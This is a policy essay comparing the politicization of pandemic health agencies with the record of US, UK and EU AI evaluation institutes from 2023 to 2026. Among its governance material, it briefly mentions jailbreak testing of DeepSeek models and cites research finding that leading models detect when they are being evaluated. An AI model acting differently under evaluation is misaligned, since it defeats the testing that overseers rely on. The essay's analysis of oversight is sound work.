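Independence did not protect Anvisa from partisan attack, while the less independent Danish Health Authority escaped it. Anvisa's protection may even have encouraged the attacks. A president who can dismiss regulators has little need to denounce them in public, but Bolsonaro had few other ways to punish Anvisa's directors. If so, protecting regulators from removal replaces hidden interference with open conflict. Open conflict is still better for anyone who needs to know whether a vaccine works, but it may not preserve trust.

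The subordinate agencies that kept most of their trust also seem to have had broad political support. In Denmark every party backed the first emergency law, and in Germany the main parties all supported vaccination while the AfD attacked from outside the mainstream. In neither country did the head of government tell supporters to doubt the national health agency. This fits the American evidence that elite cues mattered more in 2020 than the details of the CDC's conduct. Subordination can still do harm, since most Germans learned only after the emergency what the ministry had done to the risk rating.

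Britain and Sweden fit this explanation less neatly. Neither country's leader campaigned against the scientists, yet Britons judged their country's response harshly and Swedes lost confidence in their agency. Both countries had high death rates in the spring of 2020, and people may have been judging those results. Reforming a health agency would not have prevented the sharp fall in confidence in the government in England in May 2020, which came after newspapers reported that the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had driven across the country during lockdown.

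### Why six countries cannot settle the question

Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison of six to show whether independence protects an agency. Suppose only five yes-or-no features affected trust: whether the agency's head has removal protection, whether the agency must publish, whether two parties dominate politics, whether the death rate was high, and whether the national leader attacked the agency. Those features can combine in 32 ways, and six countries can cover at most six of them. Denmark had a subordinate agency, low deaths, many parties and a supportive prime minister, so any of the last three could explain its high trust.

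Death rates complicate the comparison because they affect trust in an agency and may also depend on it. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2026), Lauterbach told the parliamentary commission that Germany's excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) was 3 to 5 percent in the first year, compared with about 15 percent in the United States and Spain. He has an interest in a favorable comparison, but few people dispute that Germany did relatively well that year. The lower death rate may have protected the RKI's standing, or it may have resulted from most Germans listening to the RKI.

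Countries' legal arrangements are not random either. Sweden can leave decisions to its agencies partly because Swedes have long trusted the state. If such a country copes well, that trust may explain both the agency's independence and the outcome, and another government would not gain the trust by copying the Swedish constitution.

Comparisons within one country remove some of these problems, so the contrast between Anvisa and Brazil's health ministry deserves more weight than the contrast between Brazil and Denmark. Changes over time can also help if researchers measure trust before and after. Denmark's new law took effect just as vaccines were arriving, so its effect on trust is hard to separate from people's relief about the vaccines. Australia offers a better test because its agency is starting between emergencies. Pollsters could measure trust in the agency now, by party, and again when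 a government first rejects its published advice.

The evidence from Germany may also improve. The parliamentary commission, which has 14 members of parliament and 14 outside experts, is due to report by the end of June 2027, according to the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommission „Corona“* (2025). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Pandemieaufarbeitung* (2026) reports that experts at a November 2026 hearing criticized how Germany had divided the roles of science and politics. The commission can question the people who wrote the minutes about what the ministry told them, but it cannot determine what Germans would have thought of the RKI had it published its own rating in February 2022.

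## The record of AI evaluation institutes from 2023 to 2026

The evidence on the US center is thinner than the evidence on the CDC. It consists of official announcements, letters from members of Congress and press reports that rely heavily on unnamed officials. It includes no collection of internal emails like the one used in the inquiries into 2020. There is still a fairly good case that the center came under political control in 2026, but much less evidence that voters or politicians have divided over the center by party.

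### The founding and the first new name

The Commerce Department created the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Late that year, it published the results of joint tests with UK AISI on one leading model from each company, naming both models.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. This was an attack on Biden's policy more than on the center. That same summer, a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish the center in law, but Congress did not pass it. Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025 but kept the center.

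In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the center's main work hardly changed, and it would still test models for risks, make voluntary agreements with companies and write guidance on security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Lutnick also told the center to oppose foreign regulation of American technology, which supports her view.

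His complaint about censorship does not fit the institute, which could not regulate or censor anyone, though he may have meant Biden's AI policy as a whole. The complaint comes close to a partisan attack, since he linked the institute to a familiar Republican grievance without disputing any of its published tests. But he kept the institute and took responsibility for it, and there is no sign that he altered a finding.

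The renamed center's first major publication, in September 2025, was an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. According to NIST (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the center also found in a price comparison that a small OpenAI model cost 35 percent less, on average, for the same results.

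The price comparison doesn't measure danger and looks like promotion of American products. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American ones did. Almost anyone can agree on whether a model helped with a hacking request, but deciding which statements about China are misleading takes political judgment. The test would be overreach only if the evaluators presented contestable opinions as errors of fact, and many party claims are plainly false. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the report would bring more bipartisan support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

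### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. He was gone after four days, according to Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Lutnick about the center that August.

Accounts of why Burns left differ. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Mitchell (2026) gives a milder version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Her sources said the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked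 Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Both accounts could be true, because the department might have turned to Fall after the White House ruled Burns out. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, also describes the White House asking Burns to resign, and some White House officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic. Two newspapers therefore describe White House pressure, and the Daily Signal's account does not rule it out.

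Burns's past work at Anthropic was a legitimate reason for hesitation, since the center tests the company's models. But an agency can usually handle such a conflict of interest by keeping the person away from that company's tests. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions an objection to that. If the Post is right, the White House rejected him because it was quarreling with Anthropic. No one changed or withheld a finding, so this falls short of political control as defined here, though it partly resembles the dismissals at the CDC. The rejection also gives the center's staff a reason to worry about publishing a result that helps a company the president dislikes.

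Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, as *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported and the department confirmed. Khanna's letter is inconsistent, saying in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men. The two articles about the center that Khanna cites for the second claim were published before Fall left. Without better evidence, his departure is best treated as ordinary turnover.

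The center's judgment had counted for little in June, Fall's last full month, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks.

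The center had apparently tested the model only days before. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center's evaluations had little influence, and the decision resulted from a contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders whom the president listened to. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety research, and the article argues for a stronger center, but its account relies partly on two sources familiar with the center's work.

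Ministers may overrule their experts, so ignoring the center was not political control. But the public could not tell whether ministers had overruled the center. Anthropic claimed that the center's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of this judgment from Anthropic, which stood to gain from it, because the White House had by then told the center to stop publishing.

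### The halt to published evaluations

The first item removed was a May 5, 2026 announcement in which the Commerce Department said that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let the center test new models before release. The page disappeared within a week, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had told the center to take it down until Trump's executive order on AI was ready. That sounds more like poor coordination than suppression, since the press had already reported the agreements.

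Trump signed the order on June 2. About a week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The center continued testing models privately. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the White House did not dispute the report when it responded. A spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

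The halt was partial. On July 17 the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they had tested on a simulated attack on a company's network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the paper does not name. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research.

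NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. This was unwelcome news for the United States because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it privately. The center published the assessment anyway, which is evidence against the view that the administration wanted only findings that flattered American companies.

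Khanna complained specifically that the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers hacking, biology and safeguards, but not political content. No one has publicly explained the change. The center may have dropped the test because it was hard to defend scientifically or because someone found the results diplomatically awkward.

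### Secrecy, rivalry or control

The strongest defense of the halt is national security. Criminals might use a report on how well a model attacks networks to choose a model and learn roughly how to use it. The June 2 order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. It left the director of the National Security Agency to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. If the government was about to classify such work, it made some sense to stop publishing until officials agreed on what to keep secret.

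This is a better reason to withhold details than to withhold whole reports. The center had published evaluations for over a year without revealing usable attacks, and it published results on Kimi K3's hacking ability during the halt. A finding about a Chinese model may be less sensitive than one about an American model that the government itself uses. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy also pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

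The administration has been secretive about its procedures as well as its results. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government gets early access to new models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to keep some parts confidential, but argues that the standards and structure should be public. It adds that smaller developers will be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies know the rules.

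The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office still declined to produce key documents. Security is a poor reason for keeping the whole framework private, because a description of who tests what, and when, would help an attacker much less than a list of a model's weaknesses.

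The halt may also have resulted from rivalry within the administration. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a worsening clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead on AI. The two had been allies in pushing for the order. When several offices are fighting over a subject, a small unit without a statute or a permanent director is likely to lose work to them, even if no one objects to its findings.

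The halt seems to have helped the security officials who wanted to control evaluations more than it helped the companies. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger center with more money, and the Journal reported that developers had praised the center. An endorsement from a government laboratory can help a company sell its models, as Anthropic's use of the center's opinion suggests. Still, critics' fear that officials would mute findings to suit the tech industry has some basis, since David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

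On balance, the halt was political control. Appointees stopped a technical body from publishing its work, and concerns about security and coordination explain a pause of a few weeks better than one that lasted, with two known exceptions, until November. The halt was milder than what happened to the CDC's church guidance in 2020, because no published evidence shows anyone rewriting one of the center's findings. But outsiders would find rewriting much harder to detect at the center than at the CDC, where the guidance was already on the website and people could compare the versions.

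### Closer to the White House

The center got its third name, CAISSI, in the autumn. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump had told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." A president has the right to choose a name, and doing so shows no politicization in any of the three senses, but repeated renaming can make a young institution harder for the public to recognize.

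On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. The center had no permanent director at the time, and its director was not among the force's leaders.

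Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House's role began around April, the month Burns left.

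The informal reporting that the Associated Press described on November 8 is a looser arrangement. The two accounts may describe different stages of one plan. Informal reporting is in some ways worse for accountability, because no written rule governs who may see a draft or ask for changes. NIST director Arvind Raman was still the center's acting head at that point, and no permanent appointment appears to have followed.

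Some people welcome the move, arguing that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the argument about prominence. The center's evaluators seem to have known more about Anthropic's models than most of the people deciding what to do with them, yet the evaluators were barely involved. Experts who work close to the president's advisers have a better chance of correcting them. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget and the White House can only ask for more.

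Working in the White House also does not require anyone to stop publishing, so the administration could have given the center more influence and let it keep issuing reports. But the center's leaders would report to Cairncross, one of the officials who had told it to stop publishing.

### The British and European institutes

UK AISI went through some of the same changes and kept publishing. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a concession to Washington. The new focus narrowed what the institute studied, but a government can legitimately make that choice openly.

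In July 2026, while the US center was releasing little, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far models that anyone can download trail the best private ones at hacking. The analysis found that the gap had shrunk that year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells private models, but his newsletter quotes the institute directly. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their newest models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. The companies chose what to list, so the documents are only a rough measure of what each institute found.

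Money explains part of the difference. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two funding figures are compatible because Transformer counts both the $10 million Congress gave the center for the year and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which the center is spending over two years.

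Closeness to power does not explain the difference, since UK AISI is at least as close to the head of government. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. British ministers have so far wanted its findings to be public, and Andy Burnham asked it to publish its letter to him, but they have not bound their successors to do the same. Labour said in 2024 that it would establish the institute in law but had not done so when the prime minister moved it between departments. A later government could silence or abolish it as easily as Matt Hancock abolished Public Health England.

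The European Union's AI Office, founded in 2024, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models and demand information from the companies that make them. The European Commission can then restrict or withdraw a model, or fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act, these enforcement powers were to begin in August 2026.

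However, the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and most commissioners are politicians. The act protects the office's powers but does little to stop a commissioner from telling it which cases not to pursue. The office also faces pressure from American officials, who object to the EU's rules as a burden on American companies. The US center has a duty to oppose such rules, so two bodies that test the same models are on opposite sides of a trade dispute.

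### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Several members of Congress want to give the center a permanent legal basis. The House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June 2026. The bill would write the center's current work into law and authorize $20 million a year. Some members wanted to authorize more, but a House rule stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators think the department's mission to promote growth conflicts with testing AI for dangers, and have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department.

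Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a larger bill called the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the center, which would license outside auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. By the summer of 2026, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

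The main obstacle to the Great American AI Act was a clause overriding state AI laws, which was too broad for most Democrats. According to Transformer, the clause left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Many Republicans in Washington want Congress to override such laws, a step known as preemption, whether or not federal rules replace them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court. According to Axios, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, has since pushed for preemption in Congress.

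Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules for one model. Opponents reply that Congress has passed few rules of its own, so overriding the states would leave many risks unregulated. Neither argument depends on whether the center tests models well. But as long as the center's statute is in the same bill as preemption, a Democrat who supports the center has a reason to vote against the bill.

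A statute would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not necessarily stop a president from replacing the director or an adviser from holding back a report. The FDA has detailed statutes, yet in 2025 Sara Brenner told its vaccine officials to delay a decision.

### Whether the parties have divided

So far politicians from both parties have defended the center. On June 26, 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) calls the center's experts a trusted resource for American developers and asks the administration to let them publish "to the extent possible". He particularly valued the center's work on security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna's letter seven weeks later made much the same request in harsher terms. The September coalition included Americans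 for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, a liberal consumer group that usually wants more regulation.

These letters are evidence about politicians and advocates, and the CDC also had bipartisan support before 2020. Budd and Khanna agree partly because the center's best-known reports criticize Chinese companies, which both parties distrust. A report that led the government to delay a popular American product would test that agreement more. Khanna also blamed the Trump administration in his letter for the center's instability, so the center's treatment may become a partisan issue even if its findings do not.

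In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The share was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. More people favored testing by independent experts than by the government.

Republicans and Democrats differed more on whether they trusted the regulator than on whether AI should be regulated. In a Pew Research Center survey from the same spring, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump had just returned to office, so some of this 18-point gap would probably have appeared on any subject. Both surveys came before the events of 2026, and neither included a question about the center, which most Americans had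 probably never heard of.

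## Which lessons transfer to AI evaluation institutes

AI safety researchers have compared the pandemic with AI since 2020, but mostly to ask whether governments would act in time. They considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI systems become far more capable over years instead of suddenly. Governments would then have time to learn from early harms, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. The researchers argued that most governments had wasted similar chances with COVID-19. For example, many Western countries did little with at least a month's warning from China. Others replied that AI would probably allow years for decisions that the virus had forced within about two months. The debate included little about how a technical agency loses its credibility.

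No published study seems to compare the politicization of health agencies directly with the position of AI evaluation institutes, though recent research on the independence of AI evaluators comes closer to doing so. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) draws on finance, education, public health and science to design licensed private evaluators, but leaves political and ideological conflicts of interest to later research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates UK AISI and the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices on the same scale, but does not discuss the pandemic. The verdicts on the six lessons below are therefore untested inferences from separate bodies of evidence.

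### A statute before a crisis

Vague laws hurt American health officials in two ways. Courts read the CDC's 1944 statute narrowly after the agency used it to halt evictions and require masks, and state legislators rewrote health officers' powers while many of their voters were angry. AI evaluation institutes are less exposed to the first harm because they give no orders, which leaves courts little to strike down.

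The second kind requires only that a crisis divide legislators before they settle an agency's powers, which could easily happen to the institutes. Neither the US center nor UK AISI has a founding statute. An accident serious enough to make Congress write one would also give each party someone to blame. In the meantime, both depend on the goodwill of ministers and companies. Rost rates the FDA "strong" on its authority to correct or halt the products it oversees and UK AISI "failing", because the institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release. The ratings are one analyst's, but the two bodies' legal powers do differ.

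A law written early could become outdated, however. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, while Congress may not revisit a statute for decades. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against giving an institute a budget, a right to examine models before release and a duty to report, because an evaluator will need all three whatever it tests for.

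Some states have already passed laws on private evaluators. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California created a system in September for recognizing qualified evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

This lesson transfers, though a statute would do more to protect an institute's existence and access to models than its independence.

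### Separating findings from decisions

When one agency both measures a danger and tells people what to give up because of it, anyone who rejects the advice has a reason to doubt the measurements too. The CDC did both jobs during the pandemic, while AI evaluation institutes mostly only measure dangers. For example, the US center's report on Kimi K3's hacking ability left open whether anyone should restrict the model.

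Kalkar and colleagues make this a principle. They describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. Mokdad and Murray proposed a similar division for the CDC in Think Global Health. They would have abolished the internal review that scientists' work had to pass before release, but let the agency keep it for policy recommendations.

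The separation between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it could easily disappear. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has floated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The evaluator would then effectively decide whether the government could act, and everyone with money or votes at stake would know to pressure it. It would be safer for the evaluator to estimate how likely and how large the harm is, and for an elected official to decide whether that risk is too high.

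Critics can fairly reply that no measurement is free of values, since someone has to choose what to test. But governments can make that choice openly, as Britain did in 2025. A bare score may also be useless to a minister who wants to know what to do, but an institute can describe the likely effects of several options without recommending one. The institutes already work roughly this way, so adopting the lesson would require little change. The lesson will matter much more if they gain the power to block releases.

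### Publication rules fixed in advance

Much of the political control in 2020 took the form of delay. The White House held up the CDC's briefings and guidance, while the FDA got its vaccine standard out partly because it had to prepare for a public committee meeting. Delay works well as control when a finding has no due date, because nobody can say when waiting became suppression. The US center is especially exposed to delay, since White House officials stopped most of its reports in June 2026 simply by telling it to stop.

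A publication rule would specify before testing begins what the institute will release, when, and who may withhold it. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to record the question, system version and methods before each evaluation, and to explain any later changes. If the US center had published such plans for its tests of Chinese models, outsiders would know whether it had planned tests of political content and then dropped them.

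Complete openness would be a mistake for AI evaluation institutes, though, because publishing exactly how someone broke a model's safeguards helps the next person do it. Mokdad and Murray wanted the CDC to be legally required to release its data immediately, with privacy protections. Publishing infection counts does not carry the same risk, since it does not help a virus spread.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest several levels of disclosure. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report. Policymakers and standards bodies would see anonymous results pooled across evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. A short, fixed delay before disclosure could give the developer time to fix problems. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw.

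A harder objection to answer is that companies take part voluntarily and might stop if they could not prevent the publication of bad results. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests and shares the data with the public. That agency can buy the cars it tests, but an institute needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model. An institute could still test models after release without asking permission, and it could publish the names of companies that refuse earlier access. Rost points out that Britain does not currently require anyone to report such refusals.

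Publication rules have the best support of the six lessons, because the condition for the harm plainly exists and the harm has already happened. The rules would need a limited exception for security. For example, one named official might have to sign a written reason for any delay and send it to a bipartisan legislative committee.

### Protection from dismissal

An agency head who can lose her job overnight has a reason to give way before anyone threatens her. This pressure exists only when a political leader wants to influence the agency's work and is free to remove anyone who resists. The US center meets this condition, since its director lasted four days in April 2026. The best evidence that protection from dismissal helps comes from Brazil, where Bolsonaro could dismiss a health minister but not the directors of the drug regulator. However, the US Supreme Court has recently made such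 protection much harder to provide.

Removal protection in the United States usually means the president may dismiss an official only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in this way. Dozens of other agencies led by boards have similar rules. In 2020 and 2021, the court ruled that Congress could not give this protection to the single director of an agency with substantial executive power.

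In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct. The only reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). They sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that anyone who exercises part of that power must therefore answer to him, and that he can ensure this only if he is free to dismiss them.

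On the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". An institute founded in 2023 could hardly claim such a tradition, but it might have a better case under another exception. The National Law Review notes that the ruling need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority treated making rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power. An institute that tests models by agreement and publishes the results does none of these.

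Congress could therefore try to protect the head of a testing institute, but nobody knows whether this would survive in court, because the majority declined to say where executive power ends. The legal case for protection would be much weaker if Congress let the institute demand access to models or block their release, so lawmakers may have to choose between granting those powers and protecting the institute's head.

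An AI evaluator could also sit under Congress. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The GAO already works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. An AI evaluator modeled on the GAO could test and report but not give companies orders.

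The Congressional Research Service lists other devices, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a voting rule that requires support from the minority party. Voting rules would make it harder for one party to issue a slanted finding but easier for it to block any finding. ACIP already cannot act because it has too few members.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a new body to judge who really controls advanced AI, and its term sheet reduces independence to the questions of who can remove a member and who pays them. The US center would do badly on the first question. Britain could still protect the head of UK AISI by statute, though this would also make a poor one harder to remove. The lesson is sound in the United States too, but it mostly can't be applied there for now, so publication rules and outside evaluators matter more.

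### Stating uncertainty

Changes in advice harmed the CDC more when officials had sounded certain beforehand. *Crisis Messaging Journeys* (2025) describes how changing guidance prompted confusion and backlash online. It says a major point of contention was the reluctance of the CDC and the World Health Organization to acknowledge early findings that the virus spread through the air. This problem depends on weak evidence and an audience that notices reversals. AI evaluation institutes certainly have weak evidence, but so far their audience is small and fairly expert.

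AI evaluation institutes face greater uncertainty than public health agencies in one respect. Rost explains that a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If an institute runs an attack 30 times and the model never succeeds, the institute can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 10 percent. This estimate also assumes that the model behaved as it would in ordinary use, and Rost cites research in which leading models detected evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy. If the institute announces only that it found no danger, people will conclude that the model is safe.

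Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid result, and that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators tested. An institute could also state what would lead it to revise an estimate, such as a better way to elicit the capability or a different result from a second laboratory.

Caveats can also give people an excuse for doing nothing. A company that wants to release its model will quote the caveats and leave out the finding. If the institute announces exactly what score would change its advice, a developer might aim just below it. The institute can reduce these problems by giving a best estimate alongside the range and by keeping some test questions secret.

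Institutes should adopt this practice mainly because it is accurate. It would also remove one fair complaint that opponents could make, but the evidence from 2020 suggests that Republicans turned against the CDC mostly because of elite cues, and careful wording probably would not have prevented that.

### Several evaluators

When Kennedy's changes discredited the CDC's vaccine advice, many states turned to medical societies or to one another. They could do so because the evidence on most vaccines was already public, so any competent committee could read the same trials. Additional AI evaluators are likewise useful only if they can get the evidence. Anyone can test a model that is free to download, but a company chooses who examines its private model before release.

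UK AISI continued to publish while the US center was mostly silent, so one government's control of one institute has not silenced every evaluator. More evaluators are planned, including up to five private ones in a Connecticut pilot program. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to assess compliance. The administration may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

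These bodies add protection only if different people control and pay for them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) favors philanthropists over the monitored companies as funders of an organization that watches for signs of humans losing control of AI. But it acknowledges that AI safety donors bring their own assumptions about the risk, and that money from a single government can bring a national security outlook. Kalkar and colleagues add that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the companies' own staff, so separate organizations may share the same blind spots. To address this, *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body with members from different fields, including public health.

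Having too many evaluators could also spread expertise so thin that none of them does the job well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns AI in policing, argues for concentrating expertise in one central body because it is too scarce to reproduce in many places. And if companies can choose among evaluators, they will be tempted to choose the most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. The FDA is a partial precedent because drug companies have paid fees toward its reviews since 1992 but do not choose who carries them out.

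Two or three well-funded evaluators under different governments seem better than either one or twenty. If their results differ, each party might pick the evaluator it likes, as has happened with vaccine advice. But it would be worse to have nobody left who can contradict a false finding or point out a missing one.

### How the two cases differ

AI evaluation institutes do not order the public to do anything, so a candidate gains little from attacking them, and few voters would notice if someone silenced one. By contrast, the CDC's long silence in the spring of 2020 was obvious to reporters and to anyone looking for advice.

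AI companies subject to regulation are few and rich, which makes political control more likely. Each has a lot to gain from a favorable finding and can afford to lobby for one, whereas the burdens of health advice fell on millions of people who were harder to organize. The meatpacking case of 2020 suggests how much influence one large company can have. Rivalry offers some protection, since a company has reason to complain if a competitor receives a lenient report. But the government may have its own stake in the outcome. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* warns that evaluators need independence from both vendors and officials who have staked their political reputations on AI's benefits.

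Much of the expertise also comes from these companies. An institute would struggle to understand the models without hiring the companies' former employees, but hiring them invites suspicion. The CDC's scientists had mostly spent their careers in public health, so Kennedy had to rely on claims about money when he accused the agency's advisers of conflicts of interest. Anyone who wants to remove an AI evaluator can usually point to a former employer. On the whole, this makes the institutes more vulnerable than the CDC to real bias and to convenient accusations of bias.

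Secrecy makes it harder for partisans to attack an AI evaluation institute, because they cannot denounce reports they have never heard of. It also makes political control easier. If an official rewrote a report at an institute with a small staff, confidentiality agreements and partly classified work, outsiders would have few chances to find out.

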